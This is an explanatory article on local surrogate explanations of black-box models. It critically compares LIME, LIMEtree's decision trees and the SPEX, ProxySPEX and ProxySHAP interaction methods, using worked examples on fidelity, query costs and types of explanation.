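In the tree that splits once on segment 1, the representative inputs are the untouched picture and the picture with only segment 1 hidden. The black box outputs 0.9 for both, so both leaves now hold 0.9. The next table shows the effect when all eight rows have equal weight.

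| Tree | Leaf values | Squared error | Rows matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.08 | 4 of 8 |
| One split, overwritten | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Two levels, before or after overwriting | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 8 of 8 |

Overwriting a leaf's average can't lower the squared error, because the average is the single value that minimizes it. Replacing the average m with a value v raises the leaf's mean squared error by (v − m)². Here the error rises by 0.4² = 0.16 in the leaf that contains half of the rows, or by 0.08 overall.

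The overwritten tree with one split is exact on more rows than before, but it outputs 0.9 for every picture. It is therefore off by 0.8 when both dogs are hidden, and it doesn't show that the dogs matter. A second split, on segment 2 in the branch where segment 1 is off, solves both problems by producing the exact tree with three leaves.

Overwriting looks worse with equal weights than with LIME's weights. LIME's weights fall as more features are switched off, so the representative input always has the largest weight in its leaf. With LIME's default weights, overwriting the one-split tree raises its loss only from 0.031 to 0.038.

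### Why the match is exact

Sokol and Flach prove that an overwritten tree matches the black box exactly at its representative inputs. Each representative input is a list of zeros and ones that corresponds to one altered picture. The user has copied the black box's output for that picture into the leaf that the list reaches, so the tree returns the same output.

An overwritten tree with L leaves therefore matches the black box on at least L combinations. The explained input is always among them, because no input has fewer features switched off. LIME, by contrast, failed to match the black box on the explained input in all 160 tasks run by Koriche and colleagues.

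A complete tree matches the black box exactly on all 2^d combinations. After d levels of splits, every path has tested every feature, so only one combination reaches each leaf. That combination is the leaf's representative input, so the first proof applies to it. Overwriting changes nothing, since the average of a single output is that output. The order of the splits does not affect the outputs either, so the greedy algorithm cannot get stuck on functions such as XOR.

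The formula printed with this result, in both the second manuscript and the journal version, mistakenly sets the number of leaves to 2 raised to the number of combinations. With three features, this would give 2^8 = 256 leaves for only eight combinations. The surrounding argument gives the correct number, 2^d. A tree may need fewer leaves, as the three-leaf tree in the running example shows.

Both proofs assume a deterministic representation, in which each list of zeros and ones stands for exactly one altered input. Sokol and Flach state a stronger condition, a one-to-one mapping between inputs and lists, but the proofs don't require it. If segment 3 were already black, painting it black would change nothing, so two lists that differ only in segment 3 would stand for the same picture. The black box would give the same output for both lists, and a complete tree would store that output twice.

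The black box must also give the same output whenever it receives the same input. If a model samples its answers at random, the tree stores one answer and the next query may return another. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantees apply only to the chosen way of hiding features.

The tree is guaranteed to match the black box only at the representative inputs. Sokol and Flach describe this as full fidelity for explanations read from the tree's structure, such as decision rules and counterfactuals, but a rule can still be wrong for other inputs it covers. In the overwritten tree with one split, the rule "if segment 1 is off, the output is 0.9" is true when only segment 1 is hidden but false when segment 2 is hidden too.

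The tennis ball photograph shows the same problem with a real network. Overwriting the leaf for "ball hidden, face visible" would set "golden retriever" to 97%. But when Sokol and Flach hid segment 1 as well as the ball, the network predicted "tennis ball" with a probability of 94%. That image falls in the same leaf, so a user who relied on the overwritten leaf would wrongly expect "golden retriever".

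The choice of the representative input is also a convention, because the proof would still work if the user picked the input with the most features switched off. In the running example, the two leaves of the one-split tree would then hold 0.9 and 0.1, making segment 1 look decisive, whereas with the usual choice both leaves hold 0.9 and segment 1 looks irrelevant. Both trees are exact at one input per leaf and have a squared error of 0.16. The advantage of the usual choice is that it describes the pictures closest to the original.

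### Experiments on images and tables

Sokol and Flach compared LIME with the three variants of LIMEtree on three image collections and two tabular datasets, explaining the black box's top three classes each time. For ImageNet, they explained 1,659 predictions by Inception v3. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32×32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, they explained about 9,700 predictions per collection, made by the networks ResNet 56 and RepVGG. For the tabular data, they explained 36 cases for a logistic regression on Wine (13 features) and 2,500 cases for a neural network on Forest Covertypes (54 features).

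For the images, they painted hidden segments black and queried the model on every on/off combination of segments. For the tables, they drew 10,000 altered rows around each case, split each column into quartiles and turned each row into a list of zeros and ones. They let LIME use all the features, which gives a linear model its best possible fidelity, and tuned the kernel width for each dataset.

The next table gives the average loss for the top three classes together, multiplied by 100. The depth-limited trees had two-thirds of the maximum depth. The overwritten trees had three-quarters of the maximum depth for images and the full depth for tabular data.

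| Dataset | LIME | Depth-limited tree | Overwritten tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.72 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.91 | 2.17 | 2.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Wine | 3.2 | 0.9 | 58.0 | 0.8 |
| Forest Covertypes | 6.2 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.7 |

On the images, the depth-limited trees had a loss 69% to 82% lower than LIME's. For the top class on ImageNet, the loss fell from 0.0367 to 0.0060. The square roots of these losses give a typical error of about 19 percentage points for LIME and 8 for the tree. The loss fell by a similar factor for the second and third classes. Overwriting raised the loss only slightly, although the overwritten trees were also slightly deeper. The complete trees' losses of zero follow from the proof, so they confirm that the code works but are not a separate finding.

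Sokol and Flach write that the depth-limited tree beats LIME at two-thirds of its complexity. This comparison favors the tree because it compares the tree's depth with the number of coefficients in a linear model. With 12 segments, two-thirds of the maximum depth is eight levels, and a tree that deep can have 256 leaves. The linear model has 12 coefficients and an intercept.

An earlier result is a better argument for trees. In the second manuscript, Sokol and Flach found that trees on ImageNet matched LIME's loss at 20% to 30% of the maximum depth, and overwritten trees matched it at no more than 50%. With 12 segments, 20% to 30% of the maximum depth is about three levels and eight leaves, which people can still read. This also suggests that the network's output depends mainly on a few segments or on how they combine. If all 12 contributed equally and independently, a tree of depth 3 could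 not have an R² above 0.25.

The experiments do not establish how much worse a tree fits when three classes share it. Sokol and Flach describe building some trees for the top class alone and others for all three classes, but the printed losses for the top class are identical for both kinds of tree on all five datasets. A shared tree would normally have somewhat different splits, so the figures may come from the same trees.

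On the tabular datasets, even the complete trees are not exact, because rows with different outputs can have the same binary features. Extra depth can't separate these rows, which is probably why the complete tree for Wine barely improves on the depth-limited one. A "complete" tree also need not have a leaf for every combination of features. With 54 features, there are about 18 quadrillion combinations, and 10,000 rows can fill at most 10,000 leaves.

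The low losses of the deep trees on tabular data may also be too optimistic, because LIMEtree calculates the loss on the same sample it uses to fit the tree. This is harmless for images, where the sample contains every combination. For Forest Covertypes, however, a tree at two-thirds of the maximum depth has 36 levels and can give many rows a leaf of their own. Such a leaf has no error on its one row, but it may be far off for the next row that reaches it. A test on new rows would show how much of the advantage over LIME remains.

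Overwriting greatly increased the tree's loss on the tabular datasets. On Wine, the overwritten tree's loss was 18 times LIME's. For the top class alone, its loss on the original scale was 0.554. This is worse than always predicting 0.5, which would give a loss of at most 0.25.

Sokol and Flach attribute the harm to the representation, in which one list of zeros and ones corresponds to many rows. Overwriting a leaf replaces an average that suited the whole leaf with the output for a single row. This explains part of the harm, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. If the replacement rows resembled the others in their leaves, the average squared error could reach 0.5 only if the outputs in every leaf were an even mix of zeros and ones. The replacement rows were therefore probably unlike the sampled ones. This may be because Sokol and Flach sampled rows close to the explained case, while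 a value drawn to stand for "off" can lie anywhere outside the case's range. Whatever the cause, users should overwrite leaves only when the features are deterministic.

### Whether a complete tree is only a lookup table

A complete tree for eight segments has 256 leaves, each recording one output of the black box, so it contains the same information as a table with 256 rows. It is not the simple, readable model the user wanted. Sokol and Flach compare such a tree to extreme overfitting, and they drop the complexity penalty from LIME's objective to allow it.

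Overfitting is the less serious part of this objection. A model that memorises its training data usually fails on new data, but here the training set contains every combination a user can ask about. Like any other local surrogate, the tree is not guaranteed to hold for other photographs.

Nobody can read such a tree, and Sokol and Flach concede that its diagram may be incomprehensible, but they reply that users don't have to read the whole tree. A counterfactual or the answer to a what-if question is as short from a tree with 256 leaves as from one with four. A decision rule for an image has at most d conditions, and a program can show it as one picture with some segments hidden. They also consider tree diagrams a less appealing type of explanation because using one often takes expertise.

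This is a good argument for recording every output, but it gives little reason to put the outputs in a tree. A program can answer a what-if question by looking up a row in the table, and it can find a counterfactual by searching the 256 rows for the closest one with a different top class. These answers are exact because the user has tested every combination, and a table preserves them as well as a tree does. For what-if questions, the second manuscript suggests querying the black box directly instead of building a complete tree, provided that the black box is easy to query.

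A tree is more useful than a table when it merges rows. In the running example, three leaves replace eight rows, and the diagram shows that segment 3 never matters. But a real network rarely gives exactly the same output for two pictures, so a tree that has to match every output will merge almost no rows. To be readable, the tree has to allow some error.

A user who has queried every combination can use the table for exact answers and fit a shallow tree to it as a summary. Because the table is complete, the user can also find the lowest and highest output in each leaf. In the tree with one split, the leaf for "segment 1 off" would then show "between 0.1 and 0.9" instead of 0.5, which is less precise but true of every combination in the leaf.

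A model's owner may have another reason to avoid complete trees. According to the second manuscript, a complete tree yields more counterfactuals for each input and so may leak sensitive information about a proprietary model. The journal version presents the extra counterfactuals only as an advantage, because they make the tree more interpretable. Both can be true, and an owner who publishes a complete tree reveals 2^d exact outputs for every input explained.

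### The cost of querying every combination

Each additional feature doubles the number of altered inputs and adds one level to the complete tree. The next table compares eight features with 20. It assumes that the black box takes 0.01 seconds per picture and that each picture is 256 by 256 pixels, with three bytes per pixel.

| | d = 8 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures, and leaves of a complete tree | 256 | 1,048,576 |
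| Time for the black box to process them | 2.6 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| Memory to hold them all at once | 50 MB | 206 GB |

The user can reduce memory use by making and processing the pictures in batches, and save time by running several batches in parallel. The number of queries stays the same, which matters if the owner of the black box charges for each query or limits how many the user can send.

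With up to 12 features, querying every combination takes at most 4,096 queries. That is fewer than the 5,000 random copies that Ribeiro and colleagues used to explain a random forest, so random sampling at that scale saves no queries. With 13 features, the number of combinations rises to 8,192, and it doubles with each further feature.

Fitting the tree adds little to the total computing time. Every split on an on/off feature has the same threshold, so the algorithm only has to choose which feature to test. In Sokol and Flach's experiments, fitting one tree to three classes took less time than fitting LIME's three linear models, for depths up to 20. At a depth of 40, it took about a quarter of a second longer.

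Sokol and Flach expect d to be small in practice, because people can't make use of an explanation with dozens of parts. They also point out that the parts of a feature don't have to be next to each other. A user can treat all the scattered pieces of background in a photograph, or several words in a text, as one feature. The eight segments of the tennis ball photograph came from merging smaller ones this way. Merging 20 segments into eight reduces the number of queries from 1,048,576 to 256, but the surrogate then cannot show which piece of a merged segment affected the prediction.

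## Inputs with too many features to test every combination

A paragraph of 100 words has 2^100 on/off combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At 0.01 seconds each, a black box would need 4 × 10^20 years to process them. A complete tree guarantees full fidelity for a picture with eight segments, but full fidelity is not achievable here. The user has to decide how many queries to run, fit a surrogate to the results, and estimate its fidelity on a sample of the remaining combinations.

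Grouping the words into a few larger units lets the user cover a larger share of the possible combinations with a limited number of samples. The user can instead keep every word as a feature, assume that only a few combinations of words matter, and search for those.

### Grouping words into larger units

With few enough units, the user can test every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) divides the scaffolding of a language-model agent into five components, runs all 32 combinations and calculates the interactions between components exactly.

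In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) handle long texts by starting with large units, such as sentences, and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. They fit a linear surrogate to altered copies of the text, each with only a few units hidden, and use a fixed number of copies per unit. At ten copies per unit, a text of 40 sentences would take 400 queries. Splitting three of those sentences into 20 words each would leave 97 units, which would take another 970. Since the surrogate needs numbers rather than text, they record the probability that the language model gives to its original answer. If the model's owner doesn't reveal probabilities, they score how similar each new answer is to the original.

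In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a cheaper language model to pick out the relevant passages, then apply LIME to the expensive model, altering only the words in those passages. To test the explanations, they deleted the highest-ranked words and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell, averaged over deletions of one to 100 words. On questions about legal contracts, the average fall was 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for DeepSeek V3, compared with zero for both models under ordinary LIME.

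The zero is less surprising given that LIME had only 1,000 altered copies per document. The contract that Liu and colleagues use as an example has 6,000 words, so there were far fewer copies than coefficients. Focus-LIME also describes a smaller neighbourhood, because everything outside the chosen passages stays visible in every copy. If a clause outside those passages supports the same answer, the words inside them may seem not to matter.

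### What an interaction is

Features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Explainers that score each word separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Suppose that a sentiment model produces these scores:

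| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| Only "never" | −1 |
| Only "fails" | −1 |
| Neither | 1 |

Either word alone lowers the score by 2. If the effects added up, both words together would lower it from 1 to −3. The actual score is 2, so the interaction adds 5. A linear surrogate cannot represent this interaction and gives each word a coefficient of 0.5, which makes "fails" look mildly positive.

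The 5 is an AND interaction, which counts only if both words are present. SPEX searches for interactions in another form, the Fourier expansion. Give each feature a sign sᵢ, which is −1 if the feature is on and +1 if it is off. Any function of d on/off features is then a sum with one term for each set T of features:

f = Σ F(T) · (product of the signs of the features in T)

The coefficient F(T) gives the size of the term, and the empty set's coefficient is the mean output. For the image with a dog in each of its first two segments, the expansion is

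f = 0.7 − 0.2s₁ − 0.2s₂ − 0.2s₁s₂

With both dogs visible, both signs are −1 and the sum is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9, where the last term is the interaction. The four coefficients that involve segment 3 are all zero.

If all combinations have equal weight, each term contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance of the output. Here the three terms contribute 0.04 each, for a total of 0.12. A linear surrogate can represent only the two single-feature terms, which account for 0.08 of the 0.12, so its R² stays at 2/3 however many queries the user makes.

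### SPEX

A 100-word text contains more than 75 million sets of five words, too many to check one by one. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few Fourier coefficients are far from zero and that each of these involves few features. Their method, SPEX, finds the large coefficients as follows.

1. Choose the altered copies in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 groups and reveals only the sum of each group. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
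2. Repeat the queries with a fixed set of features flipped in every copy. A coefficient changes sign if its set of features has an odd number in common with the flipped ones. Flipping "never", for instance, reverses the coefficient for the pair "never" and "fails", while flipping both words leaves it unchanged. After enough rounds, the pattern of reversals identifies the features.
3. Subtract the coefficients found so far. Some groups that held two large coefficients now hold one, so the search can continue.

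Flipping one feature at a time would take d rounds. Kang and colleagues instead take the flips from an error-correcting code, of the kind that engineers use to repair messages sent over noisy channels. To identify sets of up to t features, this takes about t · log(d) rounds. They set t to 5 and use three different groupings, so the number of queries is about

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(d)

This comes to about 25,000 for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000.

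SPEX was tested on film reviews and on two sets of questions about longer texts, with R² measured on 10,000 random on/off combinations of features per input. On long inputs, it reproduced the black box's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than explainers that score features separately. Older interaction explainers did about as well on short inputs, but they list every possible set of features and become impractical beyond about 20. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

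### ProxySPEX

Running a large language model tens of thousands of times still takes a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three words have a large joint term, the pairs among them usually do too. They checked this on functions that SPEX had recovered with an R² above 0.9 for film reviews and captioned photographs. When they dropped one feature from a set with a large coefficient, the smaller set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time on average.

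Greedy trees are good at finding such interactions because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX therefore uses trees in place of the error-correcting code:

1. Switch features on and off at random, and query the black box.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Boosting fits one small tree, fits the next to the errors that remain, and adds up the results of hundreds or thousands of trees.
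3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of every tree and add them together.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients.
5. If it lowers the error on held-out queries, re-estimate the remaining coefficients by regression on the black box's outputs.

Calculating the coefficients requires no further queries. The expansion at each split is half the sum of the two branches' expansions, plus half their difference (off minus on) multiplied by the sign of the feature tested. In the three-leaf tree for the dogs, the lower split gives 0.1 if segment 2 is off and 0.9 if it is on, so its expansion is 0.5 − 0.4s₂. The top split combines this with the value 0.9 from its other branch. Half the sum is 0.7 − 0.2s₂, and half the difference is −0.2 − 0.2s₂. Multiplying the half-difference by s₁ and adding the half-sum gives the expansion above.

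Butler and colleagues gave each method α · d · log₂(d) queries per input, with α set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. The next table shows the resulting range of budgets.

| Inputs | Features | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | 64–128 sentences | 768–7,168 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
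| Captioned photographs | 60–85 image patches and words | 709–4,358 |

They then measured R² on 1,000 new combinations per input. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear surrogate fitted with Lasso. The gap widened as the budget grew, because Lasso levelled off while ProxySPEX kept learning interactions. SPEX was competitive with Lasso only at the larger budgets.

On film reviews and captioned photographs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries. Total time fell by less because fitting the trees also takes time. It dropped to about a third for a small sentiment model and about a fifth for CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text.

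These scores measure fit on heavily altered texts. A random combination almost always hides more than 100 words of a 300-word review, so a high R² is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate when only one or two are missing. Butler and colleagues also started from the full text and removed the features that each surrogate ranked as most influential. Removing those chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by Lasso.

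Boosted trees do worse when interactions are not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues show this with an artificial function made of ten random five-feature terms and no smaller ones. A greedy tree picks one feature at a time to split on, but no single feature is informative in this function, as with XOR. SPEX does not need a hierarchy, but it can fail if the large terms are not rare.

### A summary with its own fidelity

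Nobody can read the boosted trees, so the user sees only the terms that ProxySPEX keeps. On the film reviews and photographs, about 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity. That is still a lot to read, and someone preparing an explanation would probably show only the ten largest. Those ten terms are another surrogate, and the R² of the full list does not apply to them, so their fidelity has to be measured against the black box again.

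The choice of which terms to cut can also be arbitrary. In the dog example, all three coefficients are −0.2, so their size doesn't determine which two to keep. Dropping any one of them lowers the R² from 1 to 2/3, but dropping the interaction leaves an explanation in which the dogs contribute independently.

AND interactions are easier to read than products of signs. To get the AND interaction for a set of k features, the user adds up the Fourier coefficients of every set that contains those features and multiplies the sum by (−2)^k. For the two dogs, this gives 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8, so the second dog adds 0.8 less when the first is already visible. For five features, the factor is −32, so an error too small to affect R² noticeably can become a large error in the explanation. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form for the search because it does not amplify small errors this way.

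Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, raise a more basic objection, which is that ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees and not those of the black box. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the fact that

interaction in the black box = interaction in the surrogate + interaction in the surrogate's errors

It calculates the surrogate's part exactly from the trees and estimates the rest from queries the user has already made. For example, the tree that splits only on segment 1 has the expansion 0.7 − 0.2s₁. Its errors have the expansion −0.2s₂ − 0.2s₁s₂, and adding this restores what the tree missed. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) had introduced this correction for scores of single features, where it cut the error by a factor of up to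 6.5 compared with Kernel SHAP, a popular linear method.

For interactions, the correction can do more harm than good because the estimate of the errors' contribution is noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more, the number of queries should be much larger than d^(k−1), where d is the number of features and k is the largest number of features in an interaction. For interactions of up to three words out of 100, that means far more than 10,000 queries.

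ProxySHAP is the strongest of these methods so far. Across 54 datasets, it estimated interactions with lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it also did better on inputs with more than 1,000 features. Many of the black boxes for tabular data were themselves boosted trees, which may favour a tree surrogate, but ProxySHAP also did better on language and image models. On CLIP, with about 60 to 72 features, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX. Adding the correction made it about ten times slower there without improving the result. ProxySHAP is therefore usually run without the correction on long inputs, and the objection to ProxySPEX then applies to it too.

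### Interactions in language models

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction between these and the words "pulling" and "lever".

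Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with words like "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is better evidence than a high R², because it tests the explanation on natural sentences instead of masked text. They tested only one prompt, though, and replacing four other words would have been a useful comparison.

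In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open language models on multiple-choice questions short enough to test every combination of words. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the outputs with little error. One question has 13 maskable words and 16,384 possible interactions of the two kinds they count, so even 3% is nearly 500 interactions.

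The interactions also changed when Qin and colleagues altered the prompt in trivial ways, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Some of this instability may come from the AND form, which amplifies small changes in the output. Either way, an explanation that is faithful for one wording of a prompt may be wrong for another that looks equivalent.

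Some questions can be answered without measuring interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads, small internal components, that Llama 3.1 8B needs for maths problems. A method that scores each head separately did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, even though it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. The comparison puts ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because even the smallest budget in Butler and colleagues' design would be about 1,260 evaluations for 96 features. Still, it suggests that separate scores can be enough to find the most important parts.

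If the user only wants to know what happens when each word is removed on its own, the number of model evaluations may not have to grow with the length of the text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number needed to estimate all these effects can depend only on the tolerated error. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly enough as words are gradually suppressed, and the method needs the model's gradients, so it does not work on a black box. Removing one feature at a time can also mislead, as it does in the image with two dogs.

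## Which types of explanation each surrogate can support

A user who can test every on/off combination can choose a linear model or one of LIMEtree's three trees (depth-limited, overwritten or complete). All four surrogates support most types of explanation. They differ mainly in which of the resulting statements are certain to be true of the black box. The next table assumes deterministic features and a black box that always returns the same output for the same input.

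| Type | Linear model | Depth-limited tree | Overwritten tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature influence or importance | Yes, with signs; no guarantee | Yes, without signs; no guarantee | As for the depth-limited tree | Yes, without signs; depends on the order of the splits |
| Tree diagram | No | Yes; leaf values are averages | Yes; each leaf value is true of at least one input | Yes; true throughout, but rarely readable |
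| Decision rule | By searching; no guarantee | Yes; no guarantee | Yes; true of the representative input | Yes; true, but covers one combination |
| Exemplar | No | Yes; its output may differ | Yes; true if it is a representative input | Only from neighbouring leaves; true |
| What-if answer | Yes; no guarantee | Yes; no guarantee | Yes; true for representative inputs | Yes; true for every combination |
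| Counterfactual | By searching; no guarantee | Yes; no guarantee | Yes; true for representative inputs, but others may be missing | Yes; true, and none missing |

A smaller tree has the same guarantees as a complete one if it matches the black box on every combination, as the three-leaf tree does in the running example.

### Counterfactuals and rules from a linear model

A program can search a linear model for counterfactuals and rules, although *LIMETREE* states that linear surrogates can offer only feature influence. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares how hard such searches are for different kinds of classifier. For a linear classifier, an algorithm can quickly find both the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction and the smallest change that flips it. For a family of decision diagrams that includes decision trees, the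 smallest change is also easy to find, but finding the smallest set of features is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large diagram.

In the running example, suppose any output above 0.5 counts as "dog". The linear surrogate outputs 1.1 for the untouched picture, 0.7 with either dog hidden and 0.3 with both hidden. Hiding both dogs is therefore the smallest change that flips its prediction, and the same is true for the black box. The surrogate's outputs are still off by 0.2 every time, and nothing guaranteed that the counterfactual would be right. A linear model's main weakness is therefore its fidelity, since it can produce almost as many types of explanation as a tree can.

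### Model-driven and data-driven explanations

Sokol and Flach call an explanation model-driven if the user reads it from the tree's structure, as with a decision rule or a counterfactual found by comparing two leaves. They call it data-driven if the user picks an input and looks up the tree's output for it, as with a what-if question. In their account, an overwritten tree guarantees full fidelity for model-driven explanations, and a complete tree guarantees it for both kinds.

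An overwritten tree's guarantee covers a statement only if the statement is about the tree's representative inputs, however the user obtained it. Some what-if answers are covered. In the tree that splits once on segment 1, for example, the picture with only segment 1 hidden is a representative input, so the tree's answer for it is certain to be right. A rule usually isn't covered, even though it is model-driven, because a rule with m conditions applies to 2^(d−m) combinations, and only one of these is the leaf's representative input.

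### True but incomplete counterfactuals

The overwritten tree with one split contains no counterfactual, because both leaves have the value 0.9. Yet hiding both dogs lowers the black box's output to 0.1, and every change that flips the prediction includes hiding both. The tree's rule for pictures with segment 1 hidden is also wrong for half of those pictures.

Every counterfactual in an overwritten tree is true, because the user has run the picture it describes through the black box. But the tree can miss other counterfactuals, because it has only one checked picture per leaf. A tree with no counterfactual therefore doesn't show that the prediction is hard to change, and the smallest counterfactual in a tree may not be the smallest there is.

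In this example, the overwritten tree does worse than the linear model, which has no guarantee but finds the right counterfactual. A guarantee covering two of the eight pictures can be less useful than a reasonable approximation of all eight. Ideally, the user would have both, for example by searching the linear model for likely counterfactuals and testing each one on the black box.

*LIMETREE* is inconsistent about whether an overwritten tree can support decision rules. After defining representative inputs, Sokol and Flach list decision rules alongside counterfactuals as explanations for which such a tree has full fidelity. At the end of the same section, they write that the tree can deliver only trustworthy counterfactuals and exemplars taken from the representative inputs, and that decision rules need a complete tree.

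The stricter version is correct if a rule is a statement about every input that meets its conditions, which is how people normally understand rules. The other version is defensible if a rule describes a single picture in which every segment it doesn't mention stays visible. Someone presenting rules from an overwritten tree can avoid the problem by writing "with segment 1 hidden and everything else visible, the output is 0.9".

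### The tennis ball photograph

Sokol and Flach demonstrate the types of explanation on their photograph of a dog with a tennis ball. The ball is in segment 8 and the dog's face is in segment 3. The network's top class for the unaltered photograph is "tennis ball".

| Question | Answer | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Which segments matter most? | 8, followed by 1, 3 and 6 | A tree deeper than the one in the diagram |
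| What if the ball were hidden? | Golden retriever, 97% | The black box |
| What are the fewest visible segments that give "tennis ball"? | 7 and 8 (97%), 3 and 8, or 1 and 8 | A complete tree |
| Which rule gives "Labrador retriever" the highest probability? | 3, 4, 5 and 6 visible, the rest hidden: 98% | A complete tree |
| What would give "golden retriever" with the ball still visible? | Hiding 2, 3 and 7: 54% | A complete tree |
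| Can the prediction be "tennis ball" with the ball hidden? | Yes, if segment 1 is hidden too | A complete tree |

The importance scores are always positive and cover all three classes together, so unlike LIME's coefficients, they do not show which class a segment favours. For "tennis ball", segment 8 has by far the largest positive LIME coefficient, followed by segments 2 and 7, which border the ball and probably contain parts of it.

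Sokol and Flach query the black box to answer the what-if question because the tree in their diagram has only two levels. In its leaf for "ball hidden, face visible", the two breeds are nearly tied, but this result is an average over 64 pictures. The table shows that the black box classifies these pictures in at least three different ways, sometimes with near certainty. An overwritten tree would have given the correct answer to this question, because the picture with only the ball hidden is the leaf's representative input.

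The answers about the fewest visible segments apply only when all other segments are hidden, which is easy to miss. No single segment gives "tennis ball", not even the one with the ball in it, but three pairs do. One of these pairs, segments 1 and 8, is not enough when segments 4, 5 and 6 are also visible. One of the counterfactuals shows this, because hiding only segments 2, 3 and 7 makes "golden retriever" the top class. The published answers do not contradict the other two pairs, but Sokol and Flach do not report whether either pair is enough regardless of what else is visible.

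The same counterfactual shows why a user might need a complete tree. "Hiding segments 2, 3 and 7 gives golden retriever" is about one picture, so a single query can confirm it. Sokol and Flach also call this the smallest change that gives "golden retriever" with the ball visible. That is true only if the network does not give this label to any of the 28 other pictures in which the ball is visible and one or two of the other segments are hidden. A complete tree shows whether this condition holds, which an overwritten tree with four leaves cannot do.

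The example also weakens one of the paper's main arguments for LIMEtree, that explanations taken from a single tree cannot contradict each other. The example's answers come from a two-level tree, at least one deeper tree and the black box, and the two-level tree disagrees with the black box about the two breeds. Taking every answer from the complete tree would remove the disagreement, but its diagram would have 256 leaves.

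The first manuscript of *LIMETREE* explains what appears to be the same photograph with different segments, and one of the answers is reversed. Once the ball is hidden, hiding more segments never brings back "tennis ball". The closest Sokol and Flach get to changing the prediction is by hiding two more segments, which makes "volcano" the top class with 17%. The user's choice of segments can therefore determine whether a counterfactual exists.

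Even a complete tree covers only the classes it was fitted to. A tree fitted to "tennis ball" and the two breeds would have the right probabilities for those three classes but no entry for "volcano". The user can be sure that the tree's most probable class is also the most probable overall only if its probability is higher than the total for all the classes outside the tree. "Golden retriever", at 54%, meets this condition.

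### Importance scores from an exact tree

*LIMETREE* lists feature importance among the explanations that a complete tree makes trustworthy. Sokol and Flach use Gini importance, which scores each feature by how much the splits on it reduce error. For a regression tree, the error is the variance of the outputs. The scores are usually scaled to add up to 1.

In the running example, the variance of the outputs over all eight rows is 0.12. Suppose the exact tree tests segment 1 first. This reduces the variance to 0.08, so segment 1 gets credit for 0.04. Testing segment 2 in the branch where segment 1 is off removes the remaining 0.08. Segment 3 gets no credit. Dividing by the total of 0.12 gives segment 1 an importance of 1/3 and segment 2 an importance of 2/3.

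If the tree tests segment 2 first, the two scores swap. Both trees match the black box exactly, and the black box treats the two segments identically. Importance scores can therefore be unreliable even at full fidelity, because they depend on the order of the tree's splits as well as on the black box.

A user who has recorded all the outputs can do better by calculating the linear surrogate's coefficients. These are 0.4 for both segments and, unlike Gini importance, also show the direction of the effect.

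### What happens as the tree grows

A more faithful tree usually has more leaves, which affects some types of explanation much more than others. The diagram loses the most clarity, and a rule gains one condition for each level of depth. According to Sokol and Flach, exemplars, importance scores, what-if answers and counterfactuals stay short however large the tree is.

This is mostly right, but exemplars change in another way. Each leaf of a complete tree contains only one combination of feature values, so it contains no other input to use as an exemplar. The first manuscript of *LIMETREE* suggests also drawing exemplars from nearby leaves, for example those that differ in only a few features. The user then has to decide how near a leaf must be, whereas in a smaller tree the splits determine this.

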